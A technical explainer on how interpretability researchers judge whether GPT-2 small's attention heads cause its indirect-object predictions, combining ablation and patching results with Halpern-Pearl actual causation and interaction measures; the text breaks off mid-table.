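# Actual causation and Shapley interactions: how to tell which attention heads cause a model's behaviour

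## What does it mean to say that an attention head caused an output?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine-learning research that explains what a neural network does by examining its internal parts. In language models, these parts are often attention heads, which carry information from one word of a text to another. When researchers find heads that seem to do a certain job, they usually say that the heads cause the model's behaviour. Their evidence is usually an experiment in which they switch the heads off and see what happens to the output. How much such an experiment proves depends on what "cause" means. Philosophers and computer scientists have developed formal definitions of causation for particular events, and game theorists have developed ways to divide a joint result among those who produced it. Both can be applied to attention heads once we specify what a head computes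 and what counts as interfering with one.

### Heads, the residual stream and logits

GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, reads a text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how likely it is to come next. Between the text and the logits, the model holds one vector (a list of numbers) for each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running state of these vectors the residual stream. At each position, the stream is the sum of the token's original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result back, and the layers have no other channel between them.

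GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) follows the heads in each layer and transforms the vector at each position separately. Researchers number layers and heads from zero, so head 9.9 is the tenth head of the tenth layer.

A head computes an attention pattern, which gives each position a set of weights over itself and the earlier positions. A head "attends to" a token when it puts a large weight on it. For each position, the head adds a weighted mix of information from these positions to the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head reads is separable from what it copies. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so the only heads that can read a head's output are those in later layers.

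### The running case: indirect object identification

After "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". Predicting this word is called indirect object identification (IOI), because Mary is the indirect object (IO) of the second clause and John is the subject (S). In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) generated such sentences from 15 templates, with the names in either order. Their main score was the logit difference, which is the correct name's logit minus the wrong name's. Across 100,000 examples, GPT-2 small's average logit difference was 3.56, and it preferred the correct name 99.3% of the time. On a single prompt, a difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

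That score is easy to do well on. The mean probability of the correct name was only 49%, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that the model's accuracy on IOI is roughly 80%. The gap probably arises because a model can rank "Mary" above "John" and still rank a third word first.

Wang and colleagues looked for the heads responsible using ablation, which replaces a head's output with something uninformative. The crudest replacement is zero, but this gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the model rely on a head's average output as a kind of constant. They therefore replaced the output with its average over prompts with three unrelated names (such as "Anna and Peter went to the store; Lucy gave a drink to"), computed separately for each template. This average keeps the information that a name appears in a certain position but removes which name it is.

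They also used activation patching, in which the model runs on one prompt while a chosen component takes the value it has on another. A refinement called path patching isolates a head's direct effect. The experimenter patches one head and freezes all the others at their values from the original run, so that the change cannot travel through them.

Wang and colleagues used these tools to assemble a circuit, a set of components that they claimed carries out the task. It contains 26 of the 144 heads, grouped into seven classes.

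| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | At "went", record that the token before was "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal a repeat |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", attend to "went" (using the previous-token heads' record) and signal the same repeat |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the final "to", pick up the signal from the second "John" and turn the name movers away from "John" |
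| Name-mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At "to", attend to "Mary" and raise the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name-mover | 10.7, 11.10 | At "to", attend to "Mary" and lower the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name-mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over from the name movers when an experimenter ablates them |

The evidence for these roles is uneven, but it is good for the name movers. Their average attention weight on the correct name was 0.59. In a separate test of copying, they placed an input name among their top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

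Wang and colleagues suspected that the S-inhibition heads pass on which name is repeated and where it first appeared. To test this, they ran the model on ordinary IOI prompts but patched in these heads' values from altered prompts. Reversing the position information lowered the average logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99. Reversing the name information as well lowered it to −3.16, so the model preferred "John" nearly as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". Position evidently carries more of the signal than the name does.

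The backup heads are the difficult case. They are an example of self-repair, in which later components compensate for an ablated one. For example, *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that head 10.6's direct contribution to the logit difference rises from +0.07 to +0.21 when the name movers are ablated.

With every other head ablated, the circuit reached 87% of the full model's logit difference, but it failed a harder test. If the circuit were complete, removing the same heads from it and from the full model should leave the two performing alike, but a targeted search found sets of heads for which they differed by as much as 3.09 logits. The circuit also does not explain the MLPs, although ablating the first one was enough to reverse the sign of the logit difference. The 26 heads are best taken as a historical result, a careful but incomplete account of a very small model. It remains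 in use as a test bed because so much about it is known, and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) lists S-inhibition, name-mover and negative name-mover heads for another small model, Pythia-160M.

### The forward pass as a structural causal model

A structural causal model is a set of variables, each with an equation for computing it from the others. The values of exogenous variables come from outside the model, and the equations determine the rest. *Pearl on Actual Causation* (Hitchcock, 2021) introduces the idea with a girl, Suzy, who throws a rock at a window. Let ST be 1 if Suzy throws and WB be 1 if the window breaks. The model is then ST = 1 and WB = ST. Unlike an ordinary equation, the second has a direction, because the window's state depends on the throw and not the other way round.

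A forward pass, one run of the network from prompt to logits, has exactly this form. The prompt is the exogenous input. Write $x_i$ for the residual stream entering layer $i$, $H_{i,j}$ for the output of head $j$ in that layer, and $M_i$ for the output of its MLP. Then

$$H_{i,j} = h_{i,j}(x_i), \qquad M_i = m_i\Big(x_i + \sum_j H_{i,j}\Big), \qquad x_{i+1} = x_i + \sum_j H_{i,j} + M_i,$$

and after the last layer $Y$, the logit difference, is a fixed function of the final stream. The functions $h_{i,j}$ and $m_i$ are the trained weights at work. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, accordingly treat a network's computation graph as its full causal graph, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls this way of seeing networks standard in the field.

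An epidemiologist has to guess at the equations that relate causes to effects and argue for them, whereas in a transformer every equation is known exactly. There is also no hidden common cause, and the experimenter can rerun the same event as often as she likes. But she still has to choose the variables. In *Causes and Explanations*, Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl hold that a causal claim is true only relative to a causal model, and that whoever builds the model must decide which variables to include. These could be whole heads, heads at single token positions, or individual neurons. The weights don't determine which to use, and whether something counts as a cause may depend on the choice.

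An intervention sets one variable to a chosen value in place of its equation and leaves the other equations unchanged. To work out what would have happened if Suzy had not thrown, we replace ST = 1 with ST = 0 and recompute. Ablation and activation patching are interventions in this sense, as Asiaee (2026) explains in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*. They differ in the contrast value, which is the alternative value they give the head. An intervention can affect only downstream components. If we change the output of head 9.9, layers 0 to 8 and the other heads in layer 9 stay the same, but the layer 9 MLP and everything in layers 10 and 11 may change.

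A causal claim also depends on the experimenter intervening on the intended variable. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compared two implementations of nominally the same head ablation in GPT-2 small on a copying task. They acted at different points inside the layer, and one, which came from existing code, was faulty. Their per-head effects were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

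With interventions defined, the oldest test for causation can be stated precisely. Following Hitchcock's formulation, X = x is a but-for cause of Y = y in a model M if:

1. in M as it stands, X = x and Y = y; and
2. there is some other value x′ such that, after an intervention setting X to x′, Y takes a value different from y.

Suzy's throw passes the but-for test because the window would not have broken without it. For an attention head, X is the head's output on the prompt, and the outcome might be that "Mary" scores higher than "John". Suppose the logit difference on a prompt is 3.5 and ablating head 9.9 reduces it to 3.1. "Mary" still scores higher, so with the ablated output as the contrast value, the head is not a but-for cause of that outcome. It is a but-for cause of the difference being exactly 3.5, but so is almost any head whose removal changes the difference even slightly.

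The test also has a well-known flaw, which Hitchcock traces back at least to 1925. Suppose a second child, Billy, would have thrown a rock and broken the window if Suzy had not thrown hers. Under the test, Suzy's throw is then not a cause, even though her rock broke the window. The test may fail in the same way for a name mover head that has a backup.

### "Matters for IOI" and "caused this output"

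The claim "Head 9.9 caused the model to prefer 'Mary' on this prompt" is one of actual causation, which concerns particular events in one case. Philosophers also call this singular or token causation (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*). The claim is easily confused with "Head 9.9 matters for IOI", which is a general claim about how the model handles a class of prompts. In Hitchcock's example, we can know that Suzy's throw broke this window without knowing whether thrown rocks break windows in general.

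Most interpretability results are general claims, which Asiaee writes as averages: take a distribution of prompts and a distribution of interventions, score each trial, and estimate the mean. The estimate has sampling error. If each score lies between 0 and 1 (the share of the logit difference that a patch restores, for example), Hoeffding's inequality, the standard bound that Asiaee uses, requires about 740 trials to estimate the mean to within 0.05 at 95% confidence. A question about one prompt and one specified intervention can be answered by running the network, with no sampling error, because the network is deterministic.

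An average effect does not determine the effect on each prompt. When Wang and colleagues removed head 9.9 from their circuit, the mean logit difference fell by 0.36. The loss could have been 0.36 on every prompt, or 3.6 on one prompt in ten and zero on the rest. The head would hardly ever decide which name wins in the first case, but might do so quite often in the second. *ObserverBench* (2026) avoids this ambiguity by recording how much ablating a group of IOI heads shrinks the correct name's lead, in logits, on each prompt. These are still effect sizes, and deciding whether the heads caused the output requires a further rule.

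There is some direct evidence that the mechanism differs between prompts. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each IOI prompt that the model answered correctly. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell cleanly into two groups, depending on whether the indirect object came before or after the subject in the opening clause. Head 9.9 appeared in the representative circuit of both groups but received markedly different signals in each. When the indirect object came second, the signal seemed to mark it as the second item of a pair. When it came first, as in the Mary and John example, the cues were vaguer and related to parallel structure. These descriptions came from a language model, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive, but the split into two groups does not depend on them. "Head 9.9 matters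 for IOI" may well be true of both groups, but it doesn't explain how the head came to attend to "Mary" in either.

We may want a yes-or-no verdict on whether a head caused a single output, because that is how people ask what was responsible for an event. The Halpern-Pearl conditions (AC1 to AC3) aim to give this verdict even when a backup could have produced the same output. We may also want to measure how heads work together, which Shapley interaction values do, because separate verdicts on two heads don't show whether they reinforce or duplicate each other.

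## Why does removing one head at a time miss real causes?

Ablating GPT-2 small's three name-mover heads does surprisingly little harm to the model's performance on indirect object identification. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that ablating all three lowered the average logit difference by only 0.28, from 2.57. "Mary" typically still scored well above "John", so the name movers fail the but-for test even as a group.

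Removing the name movers raised the eight backup heads' combined direct contribution to the logit difference from +0.57 to +1.68. Ablating all eleven heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects, so adding up the results of single-head ablations would miss nearly half of what the group contributes.

### Self-repair

Wang and colleagues, who discovered the backup heads, suspected that they were caused by dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. But in *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family that was trained without dropout.

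McGrath and colleagues measured each layer's importance in two ways, on 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport a certain player plays. The direct effect is what a layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer while everything else stays frozen. The total effect is the change in that logit when the experimenter ablates the layer and lets the later layers recompute. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large, since ablating a layer also deprives later layers of its output. On one prompt, when they ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed much more than before.

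In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, later components restored about 70% of the lost logit. Attention layers that took over the removed layer's role supplied only part of this. Late MLPs normally lower the top answer's logit, and they lowered it less once the layer promoting that answer was removed. The experiments removed whole layers, so they don't identify the heads involved.

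McGrath and colleagues also use a toy model to show why an ablation with no effect is hard to interpret. Let the output be $y = x + f(x,u)$, where $u$ is the input and $x = u$ in the normal run. If $f = -x$, the second component cancels $x$, so $y$ is always 0. Suppose instead that $f$ is 0 when $x = u$ and $u$ otherwise. Then $x$ produces the output $y = u$ in the normal run, and the second component produces the same output when $x$ is set to 0. Setting $x$ to 0 therefore changes nothing in either case, even though $x$ produces the output only in the second. McGrath and colleagues ask whether responsibility lies with the component that acted or with those that would have compensated, and suggest Halpern's theory of actual causation as a way to answer.

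Some self-repair occurs because a transformer rescales the residual stream before each layer reads it, so removing one large contribution can make the others count for more. This is not the main cause in IOI, however. When *Conditional Co-Ablation* held the rescaling fixed, the backup heads kept about 80% of the growth in their effect.

A more serious challenge concerns whether backups switch on at all. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that ablation releases an opposition that was already active in the intact model. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried just over half of the verdict. They then weakened the signal in these neurons by degrees. A dose $\lambda$ of +1 leaves the signal intact, 0 removes it, and −1 replaces it with the signal for the opposite answer. A backup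 that switches on should stay at its resting level until the signal falls below some threshold. Most of the downstream units instead followed a straight line,

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda,$$

where $E$ is the unit's contribution to the verdict. The slope $\gamma$ was reliably different from zero in 68 of 81 units. In 52 of these it was negative, which means that the unit helped the verdict more (or hurt it less) as the signal weakened.

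In the IOI circuit, Ahmad and colleagues found that seven of the ten heads their intervention could reach fitted the line, all with negative slopes. The other three did not, and most of their evidence comes from small units on a single true-or-false task. Both processes may well occur. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) tracked Pythia-410M as ten retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in the text, were removed one by one. The backups' net response grew, while copy suppression (heads lowering the logit of a word that the model is already about to predict) fell almost to zero. Ablation understates the original heads' contribution in either case, and the dispute is about whether the heads that respond were idle beforehand.

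### Two kinds of missed cause

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) traces these difficulties to the but-for test itself. If Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit a bottle at the same moment, and either alone would have broken it, the breaking is overdetermined and neither throw is a but-for cause. The earlier case, in which Billy would have thrown only if Suzy had not, is preemption, because her throw breaks the bottle and keeps him from throwing.

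In Mueller's neural example of overdetermination, two neurons feed a third, and either one alone drives it nearly to its maximum, so removing one makes hardly any difference. Mueller classifies backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption, and holds that ordinary ablation finds the primary component in such cases and misses only the backup. That is right if the backup makes up for a small part of the lost effect, but ablation can miss both components if the backup makes up for nearly all of it, as in IOI.

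Preemption is easier to search for than overdetermination, because an experimenter can ablate the heads already found and see which others then start to matter. With overdetermination, there are no already-found heads to start from. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and more than $10^{43}$ possible sets, so testing every set is infeasible.

Ablation can miss a redundant head even though effects in a neural network come in degrees and the head should still have some measurable effect. Mueller points out that researchers usually pick a threshold and leave out of the circuit any component whose effect falls below it. The omissions are also unlikely to be random, because if models store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, ablation will systematically hide those kinds. However, Mueller concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language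 model. Components with similar roles usually add to one another's effects, so each remains detectable.

### Noising and denoising

Mueller advises adding a component's signal where it is absent as well as removing it where it is present. Activation patching can do both, using a clean prompt, such as the Mary and John sentence, and a corrupted prompt that lacks the information of interest. In noising, the experimenter runs the model on the clean prompt but gives one head its value from the corrupted prompt, which tests whether the behaviour depends on that head. In denoising, she runs the model on the corrupted prompt but gives one head its value from the clean prompt, which tests whether that head can restore the behaviour by itself.

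*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) shows how noising and denoising can give different results. Suppose that two components, A and B, feed a third, C, which alone connects to the output. If C needs both A and B (an AND arrangement), noising either one breaks the behaviour, so noising finds both. Denoising only A doesn't restore the behaviour, because B still has its corrupted value. If C needs only one of them (an OR arrangement), denoising either one restores the behaviour, so denoising finds both. Noising only A doesn't break the behaviour, because B still has its clean value.

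Neither noising nor denoising reliably detects a backup head that is inactive in the normal run. Suppose head A writes the answer, and a later head B writes it only if A has not. B then outputs zero on the clean prompt, and both noising and denoising B replace zero with zero. *Conditional Co-Ablation* proves that, in the intact model, a perfectly dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect as a head that does nothing at all. The experimenter has to remove the primary head first to tell them apart, and the paper bases its search method on this.

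### The interaction hidden in a patching score

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, work out exactly how noising and denoising differ. Let $a$ be the clean prompt, $a'$ the corrupted one, and $M$ the head under study. Write $Y(a)$ for the logit difference on the clean prompt, and $Y(a, M(a'))$ for the logit difference when the model runs on the clean prompt but the head has its corrupted value. Noising measures the natural indirect effect (NIE), and denoising measures the pure indirect effect (PIE):

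$$\text{NIE} = Y(a) - Y(a, M(a')), \qquad \text{PIE} = Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a').$$

The gap between them is the interaction (INT):

$$\text{INT} = Y(a) - Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a').$$

Adding PIE to INT cancels two terms and leaves $Y(a) - Y(a, M(a'))$, so NIE = PIE + INT. INT is therefore how much the head's effect changes when the rest of the model sees the clean prompt instead of the corrupted one. The rest of the model can always affect the output, because the residual stream and the other heads in the layer carry information around the head.

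Take two heads in an OR arrangement, each of which outputs 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt. The output $Y$ is 1 if either head is at 1. If we noise head A, B keeps the output at 1, so NIE = 1 − 1 = 0. If we denoise A, it raises the output from 0 to 1 by itself, so PIE = 1 − 0 = 1. The interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, which hides the whole of A's effect from noising. The same calculation works for the other arrangements:

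| Arrangement | Head patched | $Y(a)$ | $Y(a')$ | $Y(a, M(a'))$ | $Y(a', M(a))$ | NIE | PIE | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | Either | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| AND | Either | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Primary with silent backup | Primary | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Primary with silent backup | Backup | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Real heads are rarely perfectly redundant. If the logit difference is 0 with neither head active, 3 with either one active and 3.5 with both, each head has an NIE of 0.5, a PIE of 3 and an INT of −2.5.

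Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the size of the interaction depends on distance and curvature. Let $\delta_M$ be the change in the head's output between the two prompts, $\delta_B$ the change in everything that bypasses it, and $\Psi$ the function from the residual stream to the logit difference. Then

$$|\text{INT}| \le \|\delta_M\| \, \|\delta_B\| \, \max \|\nabla^2 \Psi\|,$$

where $\nabla^2\Psi$, the matrix of second derivatives, measures how sharply $\Psi$ bends, and the maximum is over the region between the four runs. If the later layers simply add up their inputs, there is no curvature and no interaction. The OR example can be written as $Y = A + B - AB$. Its mixed second derivative is −1 and both heads change by 1, which gives an INT of −1 again.

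Similar prompts should therefore produce small interactions, which matches the experimental results. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked GPT-2 small's heads by NIE and by PIE and measured the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means perfect agreement. The correlation was 0.996 for subject-verb agreement, where the corrupted prompt switches one word between singular and plural, and 0.919 for IOI with the two names swapped. It fell to 0.509 for IOI with ABC corruption, which replaces the names with three unrelated ones. For the same task in GPT-2 medium it was only 0.15, so noising and denoising can give almost unrelated lists of important heads.

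Choosing similar prompts just to make the two lists agree would be a mistake. When the experimenters swapped the names, none of the four induction heads ranked in the top 26 under noising, not even head 5.5, which had ranked second with ABC corruption. The swapped prompt still repeats a name in the same place, so the heads that detect repetition presumably behave much the same on both prompts.

### Scores for the IOI heads

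The ABC results show which heads each technique misses. The scores below are averages over 1,000 pairs of prompts, with each head's rank among all 144 in brackets.

| Head | Class | NIE (noising) | PIE (denoising) | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name-mover | +0.29 (12) | +2.58 (1) | −2.28 |
| 9.6 | Name-mover | −0.47 (142) | +1.09 (2) | −1.56 |
| 10.0 | Name-mover | +0.38 (10) | +0.82 (3) | −0.44 |
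| 10.10 | Backup name-mover | +0.11 (20) | +0.48 (4) | −0.37 |
| 11.2 | Backup name-mover | −0.36 (141) | −0.36 (142) | 0.00 |
| 10.7 | Negative name-mover | −1.25 (144) | −1.61 (144) | +0.37 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | +1.21 (1) | −0.02 (133) | +1.24 |
| 5.5 | Induction | +1.08 (2) | +0.02 (19) | +1.06 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate-token | +0.54 (5) | 0.00 (63) | +0.54 |

Denoising ranks the three name movers highest. Noising ranks 9.9 only twelfth and makes 9.6 look like one of the most harmful heads in the model, because corrupting it improves the average logit difference. The pattern is reversed for the heads that detect the repeated name and pass on the signal. Noising ranks 8.6 and 5.5 first and second, but restoring either one alone does almost nothing, probably because the corrupted prompt contains no "Mary" for the name movers to copy. A circuit built from the top of only one list would leave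 out a large part of the mechanism.

Even a large negative INT doesn't show which other heads a head is redundant with. Four of the eight backups behave much like name movers, and all four have a negative INT. But ablating the name movers hardly changed the effects of three of these four backups (9.0, 10.1 and 10.10), though one would expect them to grow. Wang and colleagues had chosen the backups for having a large enough effect after the name movers were ablated, and a head can meet that criterion even if its effect hasn't changed. Head 10.2, which is less like a name mover, behaved more like a true backup, with its effect rising from +0.05 to +0.31.

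Vaidyanathan and colleagues measure such relationships with a cross-interaction (xINT), which is the effect of noising two components together minus the sum of their separate effects. In the OR example, xINT is +1 because noising either head alone has no effect, while noising both removes the output.

The same calculation, applied to groups of heads, explains why ablating more heads can do less harm. Ablating all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68 on average, whereas ablating only the 26 heads of the circuit lowered it by 4.75. The larger ablation lowered it less on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. With the circuit intact, ablating the other 118 heads lowered the logit difference by 1.44, so they were helping the model favour the correct name. With the circuit ablated, removing them raised it by 1.08, so they were pushing the model towards the wrong name. The effect of these heads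 therefore depends on whether the circuit is intact. The cross-interaction measures this dependence as the difference between the two effects, −2.52.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues propose using INT to judge when single-head scores can be trusted, and don't take these results to mean that activation patching is broken. A large INT suggests that a head's score depends on what the rest of the model is doing, and its sign gives some indication of how. INT also takes little compute. For each prompt pair, covering all 144 heads takes two ordinary runs plus two patched runs per head, or 290 in total.

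INT can warn that a head's effect depends on the rest of the model, but an INT near zero does not rule this out. Head 11.2 has an INT of almost zero, and noising and denoising both show that it lowers the logit difference by 0.36. Yet ablating the name movers changed its effect to +0.24. INT compares only two states of the rest of the model, one where it sees the clean prompt and one where it sees the corrupted prompt. A head can have the same effect in both states and a different effect when only the name movers are ablated. Vaidyanathan and colleagues accept that INT can narrow the search over combinations of heads but cannot replace it.

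## How do the three Halpern-Pearl conditions handle preemption and overdetermination?

The but-for test changes one component and lets everything downstream respond, including any backup. The Halpern-Pearl definition also lets the experimenter hold some of the other components fixed, so that a backup cannot mask the first component's effect. *Causes and Explanations* illustrates the idea with two fires advancing on a house. Fire A burns the house down, but the loss does not depend on it, because fire B would have burned the house soon afterwards. The loss does depend on fire A if we suppose that firefighters arrive just before fire B. However, it also depends on fire B if we suppose that nobody started fire A. Fire B did not destroy the house, so a definition has to limit what we may suppose.

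### AC1, AC2 and AC3

Halpern and Pearl published a first version of their definition in 2001 and a revised one in 2005, in *Causes and Explanations*. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) simplified it. All three versions have three conditions and differ only in the second.

Let $M$ be a causal model, $u$ its exogenous input (the prompt, for a language model) and $V$ the set of its other variables. The candidate cause $X$ is a set of one or more variables from $V$ with actual values $x$, and $\varphi$ is the outcome. The notation $(M,u) \models [X \leftarrow x']\,\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ holds in $M$ on input $u$ after an intervention sets $X$ to $x'$. The symbol ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or".

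In the 2005 version, $X = x$ is an actual cause of $\varphi$ if:

- AC1: $(M,u) \models (X = x) \wedge \varphi$.
- AC2: There is a way to divide $V$ into two sets $Z$ and $W$, with $X$ inside $Z$, and there are settings $x'$ of $X$ and $w'$ of $W$, such that (writing $z^*$ for the actual values of the variables in $Z$)
  - (a) $(M,u) \models [X \leftarrow x',\, W \leftarrow w']\,\neg\varphi$, and
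  - (b) $(M,u) \models [X \leftarrow x,\, W' \leftarrow w',\, Z' \leftarrow z^*]\,\varphi$ for every subset $W'$ of $W$ and every subset $Z'$ of $Z$.
- AC3: $X$ is minimal, meaning that no smaller subset of $X$ satisfies AC1 and AC2.

AC1 requires that the candidate cause $X$ and the outcome both happened. AC2(a) applies the but-for test while holding the variables in the witness set $W$ at chosen values, which need not be their actual values. AC2(b) checks that these choices have not interfered with the process that produced the outcome. With $X$ back at its actual value, the outcome must still occur under any subset of the changes to $W$, even if any of the variables in $Z$ are also returned to their actual values. AC3 rules out causes with unnecessary parts. Without it, if dropping a match caused a fire, then dropping a match and sneezing would also count as a cause.

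The 2015 version keeps AC1 and AC3 and replaces AC2 with a single requirement:

- AC2 (2015): There is a set $W$ of variables in $V$ and a setting $x'$ of $X$ such that, if $w^*$ are the actual values of $W$, then $(M,u) \models [X \leftarrow x',\, W \leftarrow w^*]\,\neg\varphi$.

The experimenter may now hold other variables at their actual values but may not change them. Part (b) becomes unnecessary, because setting variables to the values they already have changes nothing. If $W$ is empty, AC2 is just the but-for test, so a single event that passes the but-for test is a cause in every version of the definition.

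### Rock-throwing

In the harder version of the rock-throwing story, Suzy and Billy both throw, but Suzy's rock arrives first. It breaks the window, and Billy's rock flies through the space where the glass used to be. A model with only the two throws and the window (WB = ST ∨ BT) treats the children identically, so no definition could use it to tell them apart. Halpern and Pearl therefore add SH for "Suzy's rock hits" and BH for "Billy's rock hits". The context sets ST = 1 and BT = 1, and the other equations are

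$$SH = ST, \qquad BH = BT \wedge \neg SH, \qquad WB = SH \vee BH.$$

Billy's rock hits only if he throws and Suzy's rock has not already hit. The verdicts depend on the following runs of the model.

| Run | ST | BT | SH | BH | WB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What actually happened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Suzy does not throw | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Suzy does not throw; set BT to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
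| Suzy does not throw; freeze BH at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Billy does not throw; set SH to 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Billy throws; set SH to 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Billy throws; set SH to 0 and return BH to 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suzy's throw fails the but-for test, because without it SH = 0, so BH = 1 ∧ ¬0 = 1 and the window breaks anyway. In the 2005 version, we can take BT as the witness set and set it to 0. If Suzy doesn't throw either, then SH = 0, BH = 0 and WB = 0, which satisfies part (a). For part (b), we set ST back to 1. SH is then 1 whether or not Billy throws, so the window breaks. Returning other variables to their actual values doesn't change this, so Suzy's throw is a cause.

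The 2015 version gives the same verdict for a different reason. Billy threw his rock, so we may not set BT to 0, but the rock did not hit, so we may hold BH at 0. If we then set ST to 0, SH = 0 and WB = 0 ∨ 0 = 0. Hitchcock explains that holding a variable fixed on one path isolates the influence along the other.

Billy's throw shows why the 2005 version needs part (b). If we set SH to 0, Suzy's rock misses. If Billy doesn't throw, BH = 0 and the window survives. This satisfies part (a), which on its own would make Billy's throw a cause. For part (b), we set BT back to 1. The equations then give BH = 1 and WB = 1, but part (b) also lets us return BH to its actual value of 0. Neither rock then hits, so WB = 0 and Billy's throw fails the test.

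No other witness set makes Billy's throw a cause. To satisfy part (a), we have to make Suzy's rock miss (by setting SH or ST to 0) or set the window itself to 0. Setting the window to 0 violates part (b). If Suzy's rock misses, under part (b) we can again keep BH at 0, and the window survives although Billy throws. Billy's rock never hit anything, so supposing that it did can't show that his throw broke the window.

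The 2015 version rejects Billy's throw more quickly. Whatever we freeze, SH stays at 1, so the window breaks with or without him.

### Two models of a pair of heads

The two kinds of redundancy look much the same in a pair of attention heads. Let each variable be 1 if a head is contributing to the correct answer and 0 if it is not. An upstream head has the value c = 1, a primary head follows it (a = c), and the model gives the correct answer if either the primary head or a second head is active (y = a ∨ b). Only the equation for the second head differs:

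- In the preemption model, b = c ∧ ¬a. The second head is a backup that becomes active only if the primary is silent.
- In the overdetermination model, b = c. Both heads are active together.

In the preemption model, the actual values are c = 1, a = 1, b = 0 and y = 1. If we ablate the primary head by setting a to 0, then b = 1 ∧ ¬0 = 1 and y = 0 ∨ 1 = 1, so the head fails the but-for test. If we freeze b at its actual value of 0 and then set a to 0, y = 0 ∨ 0 = 0, so the primary head is a cause under the 2015 version. It is also a cause under the 2005 version, where the same witness set works and part (b) holds automatically.

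The backup is not a cause in either version. AC1 rules out b = 1 because it did not happen. The remaining candidate is b = 0, where the backup is inactive, but this did not produce the answer, because setting b to 1 makes y = 1 whatever the primary head does.

Path patching would also freeze the backup, but it freezes all the other heads too, whereas AC2 only requires that a suitable set to freeze exists. The difference matters for the upstream head. If c = 0, then a = 0, b = 0 and y = 0, so c = 1 is a but-for cause. But if we also freeze a at 1, the answer stays correct and the upstream head seems to have no effect. An experimenter therefore has to search for a suitable witness set, which can take a lot of computation in a large network.

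In the overdetermination model, all actual values are 1. Setting a to 0 leaves y = 0 ∨ 1 = 1. The two versions now give different results.

Under the 2005 version, we may set b to 0, although its actual value is 1. If we also set a to 0, then y = 0, which satisfies part (a). If we keep a at 1, then y = 1 whether b is 0 or 1, which satisfies part (b). So a = 1 is a cause of y = 1, and by the same argument so is b = 1.

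Under the 2015 version, we may freeze b only at its actual value, 1, and then y = 1 whatever a is. Freezing c as well makes no difference, so neither head is a cause by itself. For the pair {a, b}, setting both heads to 0 with an empty witness set gives y = 0. No smaller subset passes, so the pair satisfies AC3 and is a cause. Halpern calls each member of such a set "part of a cause".

The upstream head c is again a but-for cause, since removing it destroys the answer, but some definitions don't count it as a cause. An earlier definition, from Hitchcock (2001), considers one path at a time and freezes everything off that path. Halpern uses the same equations to show that this fails. On the path from c through a, b stays frozen at 1, and on the path through b, a stays frozen at 1, so the answer doesn't depend on c along either path alone.

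The but-for test is enough for an AND pair. Let a = c and b = c as before, but let the model give the correct answer only if both heads are active (y = a ∧ b). Setting a to 0 gives y = 0 ∧ 1 = 0, and the same holds for b. Each head is therefore a but-for cause, which makes it a cause under both versions of the definition.

| Model | Candidate | But-for test | 2005 version | 2015 version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
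| Preemption | a = 1 (primary) | Fails | Cause | Cause |
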